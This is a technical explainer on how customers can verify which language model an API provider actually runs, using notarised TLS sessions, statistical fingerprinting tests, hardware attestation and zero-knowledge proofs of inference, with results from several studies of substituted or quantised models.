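The middle row follows the pattern of the conversations in *VET Your Agent*. The later messages took much longer because the client resends the whole conversation with every message. The 32nd request, for example, contains 32 questions and 31 answers.

Sending a kilobyte adds as much overhead as receiving 250 kilobytes. The prover and the verifier have to encrypt the request together before the server can see it, but they can do most of the work on the response after the session ends. This suits proving a bank balance, which takes only a tiny request, but is a poor fit for proving a model's one-paragraph reply to a long document.

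Notaries also limit the size of a session. The public notary that the VET researchers tested, which has since closed, accepted 4 kilobytes of outgoing data. A conversation like theirs would exceed that limit at the fourth message. Their own notary allowed 64 kilobytes. They suggest keeping requests short by summarising the older part of a conversation. The model would then see only a summary of those messages, so a reader judging its answer would need to know what the summary left out.

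### Slow answers and server timeouts

The prover and verifier prepare their joint computation for a maximum number of bytes, so the customer has to estimate the length of the answer in advance. She can limit the output in her request, but if she sets the limit too low, the answer will be cut off.

Once the customer connects to the server, she has to finish the handshake before the server times out. MPC-TLS requires about 40 rounds of messages between her and the notary. If each round trip takes a fifth of a second, as it might between continents, the messages alone take 8 seconds. TLSNotary measured a total of 13.3 seconds at that delay, compared with 6.2 seconds in proxy mode. Network delay also caused the failed audits beyond 800 kilometres in ProxyGPT, and a notary closer to the customer would reduce it.

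A slow model doesn't add cryptographic work, because that work depends on the length of the transcript. In *VET Your Agent*, the proportional overhead was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the slowest of the five models, at 16 per cent for the first message. But the verifier has to stay connected throughout, and a model that reasons at length may take minutes. If the server sends nothing until the answer is complete, the server or some equipment along the route may close the idle connection.

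Streaming keeps the connection active, but the customer may not be able to read the words as they come in. TLSNotary's benchmarks use deferred decryption, which leaves the response encrypted until all of it has arrived. Streaming also makes the response much longer, because the server wraps each piece of text in its own JSON. If an answer has 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, and every token comes with 150 bytes of wrapping, the response grows from about 4 kilobytes to 154, more than twice what the VET researchers' notary allowed. The reader also has to piece the answer together from a thousand fragments.

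The customer may also have to change the headers her software sends. TLSNotary tells users to ask the server to send an uncompressed response and close the connection afterwards. If she didn't ask for an uncompressed response, the server might send compressed data, in which she couldn't reveal one word and hide the next.

A customer can avoid most of these difficulties by notarising the answer after the model has finished. She makes the original call normally, at full speed and with streaming if she likes, then opens a short notarised session to fetch the stored record. Opacity does this with Cloudflare's log, and ProxyGPT's volunteers apparently do it with saved conversations. The reader has to trust that the record matches what the model wrote. This requires little extra trust if the provider keeps the record, but if a gateway keeps it, the reader has to trust another company as well.

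Fetching the record also solves the problem of long prompts if the record includes the prompt, because the prompt then arrives as part of the response, where each kilobyte adds little to the customer's upload. For the question about the long report, she would send a request of about half a kilobyte and receive 110 kilobytes. By TLSNotary's formula, her upload would fall from 1,025 megabytes to about 34.

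## Can the text itself reveal the model, and does notarisation help?

A single notarised answer is usually weak evidence about which model wrote it, but a few hundred answers can be strong evidence. Each answer shifts the odds between two candidate models X and Y a little. If the answers are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P_X(y_1, \dots, y_n)}{P_Y(y_1, \dots, y_n)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_X(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_Y(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

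Suppose a customer asks for a random number between one and ten. Language models tend to pick some numbers more often than others. Say that heron-large picks seven in 60 per cent of its answers and heron-mini in 40 per cent. One answer of seven favours heron-large by only 1.5 to 1. If she asks 100 times and gets 60 sevens, the ratio is $1.5^{60} \times (2/3)^{40} = 1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1.

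This calculation needs both models' probabilities, which an auditor rarely knows. So she collects answers from a reference, a copy of the named model that she has reason to trust, and tests whether the API's answers look like the reference's.

### Why partial substitution is hard to catch

A provider that substitutes only some of the time is much harder to catch. If it sends a share $r$ of requests to the cheaper model, the chance that $n$ requests include at least one substituted answer is

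$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

When $r$ is 10 per cent, 22 requests give the auditor a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one substituted answer. But she may not be able to pick it out, because nothing marks it as substituted.

She has to look for its effect on the whole sample instead. In the example, substituting 10 per cent of requests lowers the share of sevens from 60 per cent to 58, but chance alone typically moves the share in 100 honest answers by about five points. For a test that wrongly flags an honest provider 5 per cent of the time and detects a dishonest one 80 per cent of the time, she needs about 37 answers if the provider substitutes every request and about 3,700 if it substitutes a tenth of them, even if she knows the exact distribution of heron-large's answers. The number of answers needed grows as $1/r^2$ because the effect shrinks in proportion to $r$, while the noise falls only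 with the square root of $n$.

She needs far fewer if the cheaper model sometimes writes things that the real one almost never would. Suppose that 1 per cent of heron-large's answers look odd by some measure, compared with half of heron-mini's. In 200 answers, an honest provider would produce about two odd ones, and a provider that used heron-mini for a tenth of requests would produce about twelve.

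### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this comparison into a two-sample test, with the same prompts for the API and the reference. The best of the tests they tried counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If $\bar{k}$ is the average count over pairs of answers to the same prompt, the distance between the two sets is

$$\bar{k}(\text{ref}, \text{ref}) + \bar{k}(\text{API}, \text{API}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{ref}, \text{API})$$

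Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two API answers also agree at 12, and a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. (The paper rescales the counts.) To test whether chance could explain a distance this large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

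The researchers used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia, with ten answers to each. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked copies. A harder version compared characters instead of tokens, which is necessary when the models split text differently. It still detected every swap between model families, and about three quarters of the swaps between the closest Llama models.

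They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. The output of one host's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily fraudulent, since a watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting also changes the text. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says the company learned of the work only on publication.

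About six months later, Cai and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Classifiers they trained to tell a quantised copy's text from the original's were right only about half the time, no better than chance. In the later version of their paper, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and say that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

### Log-probabilities

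Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers carry much more information than the text. For example, two models might both answer "1879", but one with a probability of 0.93 and the other with 0.71.

The numbers aren't stable, however. A server processes many customers' requests together, and both the mix of requests and the type of processor can slightly change the arithmetic. Fu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that the variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. An auditor who expected an exact match with her reference would therefore accuse honest providers. Cai and colleagues concluded that this variation defeats log-probability checks in production.

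Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got round the problem by averaging. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this ten times. Later they do the same again. If $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two occasions, and $m$ is the number of tokens, the test measures

$$S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i \right|$$

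and uses shuffling to judge whether $S$ is too large to be chance.

They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some copies had a little extra training, and others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. Their test scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Gao's test scored 0.670. Their test could detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights. Running it every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

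The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Chauvin and colleagues compare an API with its own earlier behaviour. Their test responds to any lasting change, including new processors or inference software. If an auditor used it to compare a host with a reference on different hardware, it might flag an honest host just because the hardware differed. The test therefore detects change well but is poor evidence of which model is running. It also works only where the API returns log-probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues found at 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large router.

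### One-word answers

The random-number example is close to a real method. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for random choices such as a number, colour, animal, city or coin flip. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 all thirty times. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

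To check an endpoint, the auditor compares its answers with those from a trusted deployment of the same model, and accepts the label if the distance is below a threshold. With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both rates were 10.6 per cent.

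An error rate of 7.3 per cent is too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were dishonest, the test would catch about 46 of them but would also flag about 69 honest ones, so only 40 per cent of the flagged endpoints would be dishonest. The error rate would probably be higher in practice, because the 7.3 per cent figure comes from comparing two halves of the same model's answers. When the reference came from a different provider, the test's score on the 0.5-to-1 scale fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

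Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers differed more than the most similar pairs of different models did. Even GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI differed almost as much as two unrelated models typically do. Bruckner notes that updated weights or approved quantisation could explain such gaps. The survey left out models that always reason before they answer, because reasoning changes how they pick the word.

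In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for resellers, with five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests in total. They calculate a p-value for each question, which is the chance of seeing so large a difference if the reseller were honest. They then combine the five p-values in a way that gives most weight to the smallest, so one revealing question is enough. For example, if one question had a p-value of 0.001 and the other four had 0.5, the combined p-value would be about 0.005. The 16 models they tested included closed ones such as GPT-6 Luna. They tried all 240 ways of replacing one model with another and report high detection rates. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost less than five cents.

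Their method can also estimate the share of requests that the reseller sends to a substitute model. If the reference returns "seven" 60 per cent of the time, the suspected substitute 40 per cent and the reseller 55 per cent, the best estimate is that the substitute answers a quarter of the reseller's requests. Miao and colleagues tested this estimate only in simulations, which assume that the reseller picks those requests at random. They also warn that a hidden system message or a changed sampling setting can make an endpoint fail the test even when it runs the right model.

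An agent's choice of which software tool to use next is another kind of short answer. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that compares these choices with those of a trusted reference. The test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs the researchers tried.

### Looking for answers the model would not write

An auditor who has the named model's weights can not only compare samples but also calculate how likely the model was to write each answer. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) rank the API's answer to each prompt among answers from a local copy. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so answers that bunch at one end suggest a different model. The prompts can be ordinary, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise an audit and send those requests to the real model.

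Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution that counts odd answers. It has three steps:

1. Score each answer by how surprising its tokens are to the named model. The surprise $s_t$ of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If $H_t$ is the surprise that the model would expect at that position and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance, the answer's score is

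$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

2. Recalculate the scores at different temperatures (the temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a server picks tokens) and keep the one at which they average closest to zero. This allows for honest providers that use different settings.
3. Count the answers with scores above 3, and flag the API if there are too many. The limit comes from running the same procedure on the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and it turned out to be between five and eight answers in 200.

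The researchers collected 143,955 responses through real APIs. They judged 26 endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, to be honest on the basis of the providers' documentation and a short check. The test wrongly flagged none of these endpoints in more than 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. To measure its power, they mixed a substitute's real API responses with text that they generated from the named model. Here is how often the test caught a provider that substituted 10 per cent of 200 requests:

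| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
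| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of the 16 cases. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the named model, which is the substitute most like it. The test did worst on long answers from the developer's own platform, where it caught at most 7 per cent of cheats even with 400 requests, a quarter of them substituted. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

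### Why the studies disagree

Mei and colleagues ran Gao's test and Zhu's test on the short answers, and neither ever detected a provider that substituted another model for 10 per cent of requests. Gao and colleagues had reported a power of 77.4 per cent, but their simulated provider substituted the model for every answer, and the auditor knew exactly which settings an honest provider would use. Mei and colleagues made both tests tolerate the whole range of legitimate settings. Those settings can change the answers a lot, so a test that tolerates them will also miss the small difference that 10 per cent substitution makes to an average. They also gave Gao's test only two answers per prompt, although it did no better with ten in a separate check on Qwen.

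The studies also define cheating differently. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed quantised copy as a substitution, while Mei and colleagues accept some quantised copies as legitimate. Mei and colleagues' test hardly ever flagged three Qwen endpoints that stored weights in 4 bits. Passing an 8-bit copy is correct by their standard, which allows some of them, but a customer who paid for full precision may disagree. The test flagged another endpoint, which openly adds its own system message, in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. The researchers had set this endpoint aside as a special case.

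The later results therefore refute the broadest version of Cai and colleagues' conclusion, because text alone can cheaply expose a different model even when it answers only 10 per cent of requests. But their warning about subtle substitutions still holds for quantised copies and close relatives of the named model, which save the provider money and are the hardest to detect.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

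The best evidence that real services substitute models comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

The researchers tested three of the services between September and December 2025, with eight models on each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the nearest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83 per cent) matched a different model from the one the service named. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, although the service charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI did. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, LLMmap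 wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Gao's test flagged about 5 per cent of honest cases and missed 19 per cent of substitutions.

Tool error is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches out of 24, but LLMmap may not always have identified the right substitute. On two services, it matched the supposed GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which seems too good for such a small model. LLMmap can only choose from its database, so the services may have been running a model that wasn't in it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

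A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee normal performance either. All three services passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent on their APIs, compared with 84 per cent on Google's. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money. If so, the weights claim would be true, but the customer would still have received much worse answers than she paid for.

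### Where the reference comes from

Every test of a model's identity needs a trusted reference. For an open model, the auditor can download the weights and run them on her own or rented hardware. For a closed model sold by a reseller, she can use the developer's own API, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did. She then has to trust the developer, which is usually reasonable when the suspect is the reseller.

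When the developer of a closed model is the suspect, nobody outside the company has a trusted copy to compare against. If `api.provider.example` had served heron-mini as heron-large since release, every outside sample of "heron-large" would come from heron-mini, and comparing the samples would reveal nothing wrong. An auditor could check whether the API had changed over time or differed from the same model on a partner's cloud, but neither check would show which weights the developer had promised.

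The developer could solve this by cooperating. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hidden mark in the reasoning summary that some APIs return with the answer. During a one-time set-up, an auditor gets trusted access to each model, assigns it a secret list of words, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. If the list covered a quarter of the words in unmarked summaries, a 100-word unmarked summary would contain about 25 listed words, give or take four. If a summary of that length contained 45, the auditor could be confident that the add-on had been used.

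The method reliably detects a model of a different family or size, but the mark is in the summary, not the answer. A provider could use heron-large for the summary and heron-mini for the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only the summary if the two come from separate systems.

### What notarisation adds

All these tests depend on the auditor reporting her samples honestly. In the random-number example, she could make heron-large look like heron-mini by changing 20 of 100 answers in a log file, and no statistical test could detect the change. If she notarises the sessions, anyone who trusts the notary can trust that the answers came from the API. They can also rerun her test on the same answers or apply a different one, including better tests published later.

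Notarisation would have been useful in the shadow API audit. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was written, so nobody can query them again. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to keep and publish raw responses so that others can re-examine them, but readers still have to trust the researchers that the files are genuine. Notarised transcripts would remove that doubt, and would also prove that the service had labelled each response with the expensive model's name.

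As with a single answer, notarisation adds no statistical power, and it doesn't show whether the auditor left out samples that didn't suit her. Guan, who proposes that providers sign their responses, describes signatures as complementing fingerprints and equality tests, not replacing them.

The auditor also needs to be able to show that her reference answers are genuine. If she ran an open model herself, she can publish her settings and let others produce their own reference answers. If she used a developer's API, a reseller could accuse her of inventing the reference answers, so she should notarise her sessions with both the developer and the reseller.

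The data and time required are manageable for short questions. By TLSNotary's projection, 250 separate MPC-TLS sessions with half-kilobyte requests would upload about 7.5 gigabytes, which takes 50 minutes on the 20-megabit cable connection. Sending all 250 requests in one session would reduce this to about 1.3 gigabytes, if the notary accepts a session that large and the server keeps the connection open. In proxy mode, 250 sessions of 1.6 seconds each would take less than seven minutes. API-TAIL's 200 ordinary prompts would take longer if they were long.

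Notarisation can also preserve a record of a closed model's behaviour for later comparison. A customer could notarise 250 answers from heron-large on the day of its release and repeat the questions six months later. If the answers had clearly changed, the provider couldn't claim that she had made up the earlier ones. The provider could still blame a change in the software around the model, and the comparison wouldn't show which weights ran on the first day.

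## What would prove which weights ran?

A customer needs evidence that links the answer to a particular set of weights. She can't produce it alone, because the computation happens on the provider's machines. The provider has to identify the exact weights in a form it can't change later without detection, and then show that those weights produced the answer.

### Committing to the weights

A provider can commit to its weights by publishing a hash of them. If $W$ stands for the model's files joined in a fixed order, the provider publishes

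$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(W)$$

The hash is 32 bytes long, however large the model is. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of weights with the same hash. It also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a company can publish it even for a closed model.

A quantised copy has different bytes, so it has a different hash. An honest host that serves an 8-bit copy has to publish a separate hash for it and explain how it made the copy.

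The hash is of little use until someone links it to the model customers think they are buying. A dishonest provider could publish the hash of heron-mini's files as the hash of heron-large, then truthfully prove that every answer came from the committed weights. Anyone can download an open model's files and compute the hash themselves, but customers of a closed model need a trusted evaluator to hash the same files it tests.

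South, Camuto and colleagues, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, propose a way to prove which weights ran without revealing them. The developer runs the model on a benchmark and publishes zero-knowledge proofs that the committed weights produced the outputs. If a customer later gets proof that the same weights answered her question, she knows the answer came from the model with those benchmark scores, which may be more useful to her than knowing the model's name.

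### From start-up to a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence of which weights a machine loaded, and the evidence starts to build up when the machine is switched on. Each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and the hardware combines that hash with the value already in a protected register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{hash}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \mathrm{hash}(\text{next piece}))$$

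Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything that ran and in what order. This is called measured boot. For a model server, it would work roughly like this:

1. The firmware measures the operating system.
2. The operating system measures the server software.
3. The server software hashes the weight files and adds that hash to a register before loading them.
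4. The hardware signs a report of the register values with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.

To check the report, a reader builds the published source code, repeats the hashing and compares the results. Cai and colleagues outline such a design for model APIs.

The third step depends on the server's code, because the hardware can't identify which files are a model's weights. A program could hash heron-large and then load heron-mini. The report would identify that program accurately, but only someone who read its source code would notice the substitution.

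Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. The hardware encrypts data travelling between the chips, and the reader checks one report from Intel's hardware and another from Nvidia's.

This protection slows inference only slightly. Cai and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 and described the overhead as modest. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on H100s, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid got the loss down to between 1 and 3 per cent. Throughput fell by 30 to 40 per cent with standard serving software, but they traced this to settings that a provider can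 change. The GPU calculates at full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting commands and data sent between chips.

### A receipt for each answer

A hardware report describes a machine, often as it was at start-up, and isn't tied to any particular answer. Tsyrulnikov's July 2026 Internet-Draft, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes that the server software also sign a receipt for every response. The software creates the signing key inside the TEE, and the hardware report covers the public half. The provider's staff therefore can't sign whatever they like, as they could with an ordinary company key.

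For the sample call, the main fields of a receipt would look something like this, although real receipts use a compact binary format:

```
model_id:              heron-large
model_version:         2026-08-14
model_hash:            [hash of the model's files]
model_hash_scheme:     sha256-manifest
request_hash:          [hash of the request]
response_hash:         [hash of the response]
attestation_doc_hash:  [hash of the hardware's report]
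enclave_measurements:  [register values]
iat:                   1796117402
eat_nonce:             [random value chosen by the customer]
```

The `sha256-manifest` scheme computes the model's hash from a list of file hashes, which can cover the tokeniser and configuration as well as the weights.

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a receipt alone doesn't prove which weights ran. The server software writes `model_hash` itself, so the reader has to check the measured code to confirm that the machine loaded and ran the hashed files. The hash also covers the files as stored, and the software could quantise the weights while loading them. A receipt with the correct hash for heron-large could therefore come from a server running an 8-bit copy, unless the code rules this out.

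A bigger gap is that the draft covers only processors with Intel's or Amazon's protection, not GPUs or other accelerators. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that a GPU was in its protected mode. Since the GPU does nearly all of a large model's calculation, anyone reading a receipt also needs a separate report from the GPU.

The time in `iat` comes from the server's own clock. The customer knows the receipt is fresh if it contains the random value she has just sent, but someone who reads it a year later can't tell when she chose that value. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding an independent timestamp, for example from a public log. A notary could also supply one if the customer notarises the session in which she receives the receipt.

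The draft is a work in progress, and Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, describes its own implementation as a demonstration.

### When the TLS key belongs to the measured software

Even without receipts, a notarised session can prove which weights ran if the server's TLS key exists only inside the TEE. The certificate normally shows only who controls the domain, but with this arrangement, known as attested TLS, it also identifies the software at the other end.

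Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* explains how the company's BlindLlama service does this. The server creates its TLS certificate inside the protected environment, and the hardware's report includes a hash of that certificate alongside hashes of the code and the weights. The customer's program checks the certificate from its own connection against the hash in the report. Without this check, a dishonest provider could answer from a machine running heron-mini and pass on a genuine report from another machine running heron-large.

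The comparison convinces only the customer, because she could still have edited her saved copy of the answer. If she notarises the session, she can convince other people as well:

1. The customer and the notary run an MPC-TLS session with `api.provider.example`.
2. The customer obtains the hardware report. It doesn't matter who gives it to her, because the hardware signed it.
3. She publishes the transcript, the certificate and the report.
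4. A reader makes the usual checks on the transcript, which show that whoever held the certified key sent the response.
5. The reader checks the report's signature and finds the hash of the same certificate in it. The holder of the key was therefore the measured software.
6. The reader compares the measurements with the published source code and the published hash of heron-large.

If the code loads only weights with that hash and answers only with them, heron-large wrote the sentence about the Tay Bridge. A dishonest provider can no longer produce an identical transcript with heron-mini, because the key it would need cannot leave the software that runs heron-large.

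This conclusion depends on several conditions that an ordinary notarised session doesn't need.

The TLS connection has to end inside the TEE. If a content delivery network decrypts the traffic first, the certificate identifies the network's machine and doesn't link the session to the TEE. The reader also has to check the certificate from this session, because the provider could get a second certificate for an ordinary server at the same address. But if the provider claims that all its servers are protected, a notarised session with an unprotected one is evidence against that claim.

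Large providers run many machines, which makes the key harder to contain. One solution is a key server that gives secrets only to machines with the right measurements. In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a design with such a server, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. The reader must then also trust the key server or check its measurements.

The measured software mustn't pass the question to an unmeasured machine either. Phala, a company that sells access to models running in TEEs, uses a gateway that checks the next server's hardware and ties the connection to that server's verified key. But Phala's *Provider Verification* describes the origin of the weights as "not generally proven today". A customer can therefore have good evidence that she reached protected hardware without proof of which model answered.

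The weights must also stay the same after the hardware reports them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a November 2026 attack on the provider NEAR AI that shows how this could fail. The attacker exploited software flaws, including one in a function for updating the model's weights, to run malicious code inside the protected environment. The hardware worked properly, but the software it had identified was vulnerable. In another incident that month, a breached server at Phala turned out to be running in a developer bypass mode.

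Miller found only one professional audit of the software these services depend on. Volunteers had reviewed some of it and missed serious flaws. Publishing the source code therefore helps only if someone competent reads it. Public logs of hardware reports and code changes at least let people check later what ran on a given day.

Finally, the hardware has to resist attacks by its owner. Companies usually buy TEEs to protect their data on somebody else's cloud, but here the provider being checked may have the machine in its own building. Researchers have broken several generations of this hardware, through software and through physical access to the chips. Nvidia's protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, as noze points out. A large provider could afford such an attack, although it would have to defeat the hardware on many machines to save much money.

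The notary must be honest too, as in any notarised session. But if the server also signs a receipt inside the TEE, the reader doesn't have to rely on the notary to confirm the text.

### Proving the computation itself

Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, and then proves a statement about each answer:

$$h = \mathrm{Commit}(W) \quad \text{and} \quad y = \mathrm{Model}_W(x, s)$$

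The proof would show that the provider knows weights $W$ that match the published commitment $h$, and that running the model with those weights on the prompt $x$ gives the answer $y$. The server picks tokens using random numbers generated from a seed $s$. According to Lagrange, the company behind the DeepProve system, the checker needs the input, the output, the commitment and some verification keys, but not the weights.

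For this statement to be useful in a dispute, the prompt $x$ must be everything the model read, including any instructions the provider added, and the provider must not be able to choose the seed afterwards. Otherwise the provider could let heron-mini answer and, if asked for a proof, look for a seed that makes heron-large write the same sentence. If heron-large writes "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879" 60 per cent of the time, one or two tries would usually be enough. The customer can prevent this by sending her own seed with the request.

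Checking a proof can take far less work than running the model. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a product is easier to check than to compute. To check a claim that $AB = D$, the checker can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Dr$. If the matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the check takes about 50 million. A wrong $D$ will almost certainly fail if the numbers in $r$ come from a large enough range.

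Proof systems for language models extend this idea with the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a whole calculation to a claim about a few values. The provider proves that those values match its commitment, so the checker never sees the matrices. For steps that aren't multiplications, the provider can show that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct results.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines these techniques to prove complete answers from two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million weights. The smallest version of Google's newer Gemma 3 has 270 million. Splitting the work between several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

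*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) saves time by proving a whole transcript at once. A model generates one token at a time, but each token depends only on the ones before it, so a single pass over the finished text reproduces all the values the model computed while generating it. For a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, this made proving 767 times as fast as in an earlier system.

Much larger models followed within months. In August the company Attestable announced results for a model with 31 billion weights, but noze notes that the company didn't name its proof system or release anything outsiders could test. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is open source. Anthropic wants customers to be able to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the answer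 in transit.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per minute | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 150 | 0.42 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 3,180 to 4,620 | 0.16 to 0.65 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 6,600 | 17 s |

The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The FlashProve speed reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) was measured on a single H100. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, and that the work of proving depends on that number, not the total. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, roughly 86,000 times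 the size of the sample response.

A mistake in such a complicated system could let a provider prove something false. According to 杨, 95 per cent of FlashProve's published repository is formal proofs written in the language Lean, which a computer can check.

杨 also reports that the weights in the test took up 232 gigabytes, which is less than five bits per weight. FlashProve therefore proved answers from a quantised copy of Llama 4 Maverick. That is fine if the provider discloses it, but a customer who has paid for full precision should check which version the commitment covers.

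The main obstacle is cost. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If a provider raised its prices in proportion, the sample call would cost about five or six cents instead of seven hundredths of a cent, which is cheap for one important answer but far too expensive for everyday use.

Providers could instead prove only some of their answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small fraction of requests this way and reports a throughput loss of less than 1 per cent. If a proof takes 80 times as much computation as an answer, proving one answer in 10,000 adds 0.8 per cent to the provider's computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace the full proof with a lighter check that also relies on sampling.

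Spot checks like these are much more powerful than the statistical tests, because a provider can't produce a valid proof for a substituted answer. If the provider substitutes a tenth of its answers, checking 22 random requests will probably expose it. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove and can't change them afterwards. A customer can meet the second condition by notarising the answers before she asks for the proofs.

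### Where TLS proofs and model proofs meet

A zero-knowledge proof of an answer needs no notary, since anyone can check it and the customer can't alter the text without invalidating the proof. Like a provider's signature, it remains valid when a reseller passes it on. But it doesn't show who sent the answer or when. Anyone with the weights can make such a proof, so a proof for an open model might come from the customer's own computer. To show that a particular provider gave the answer, the customer still needs a notarised session or the provider's signature.

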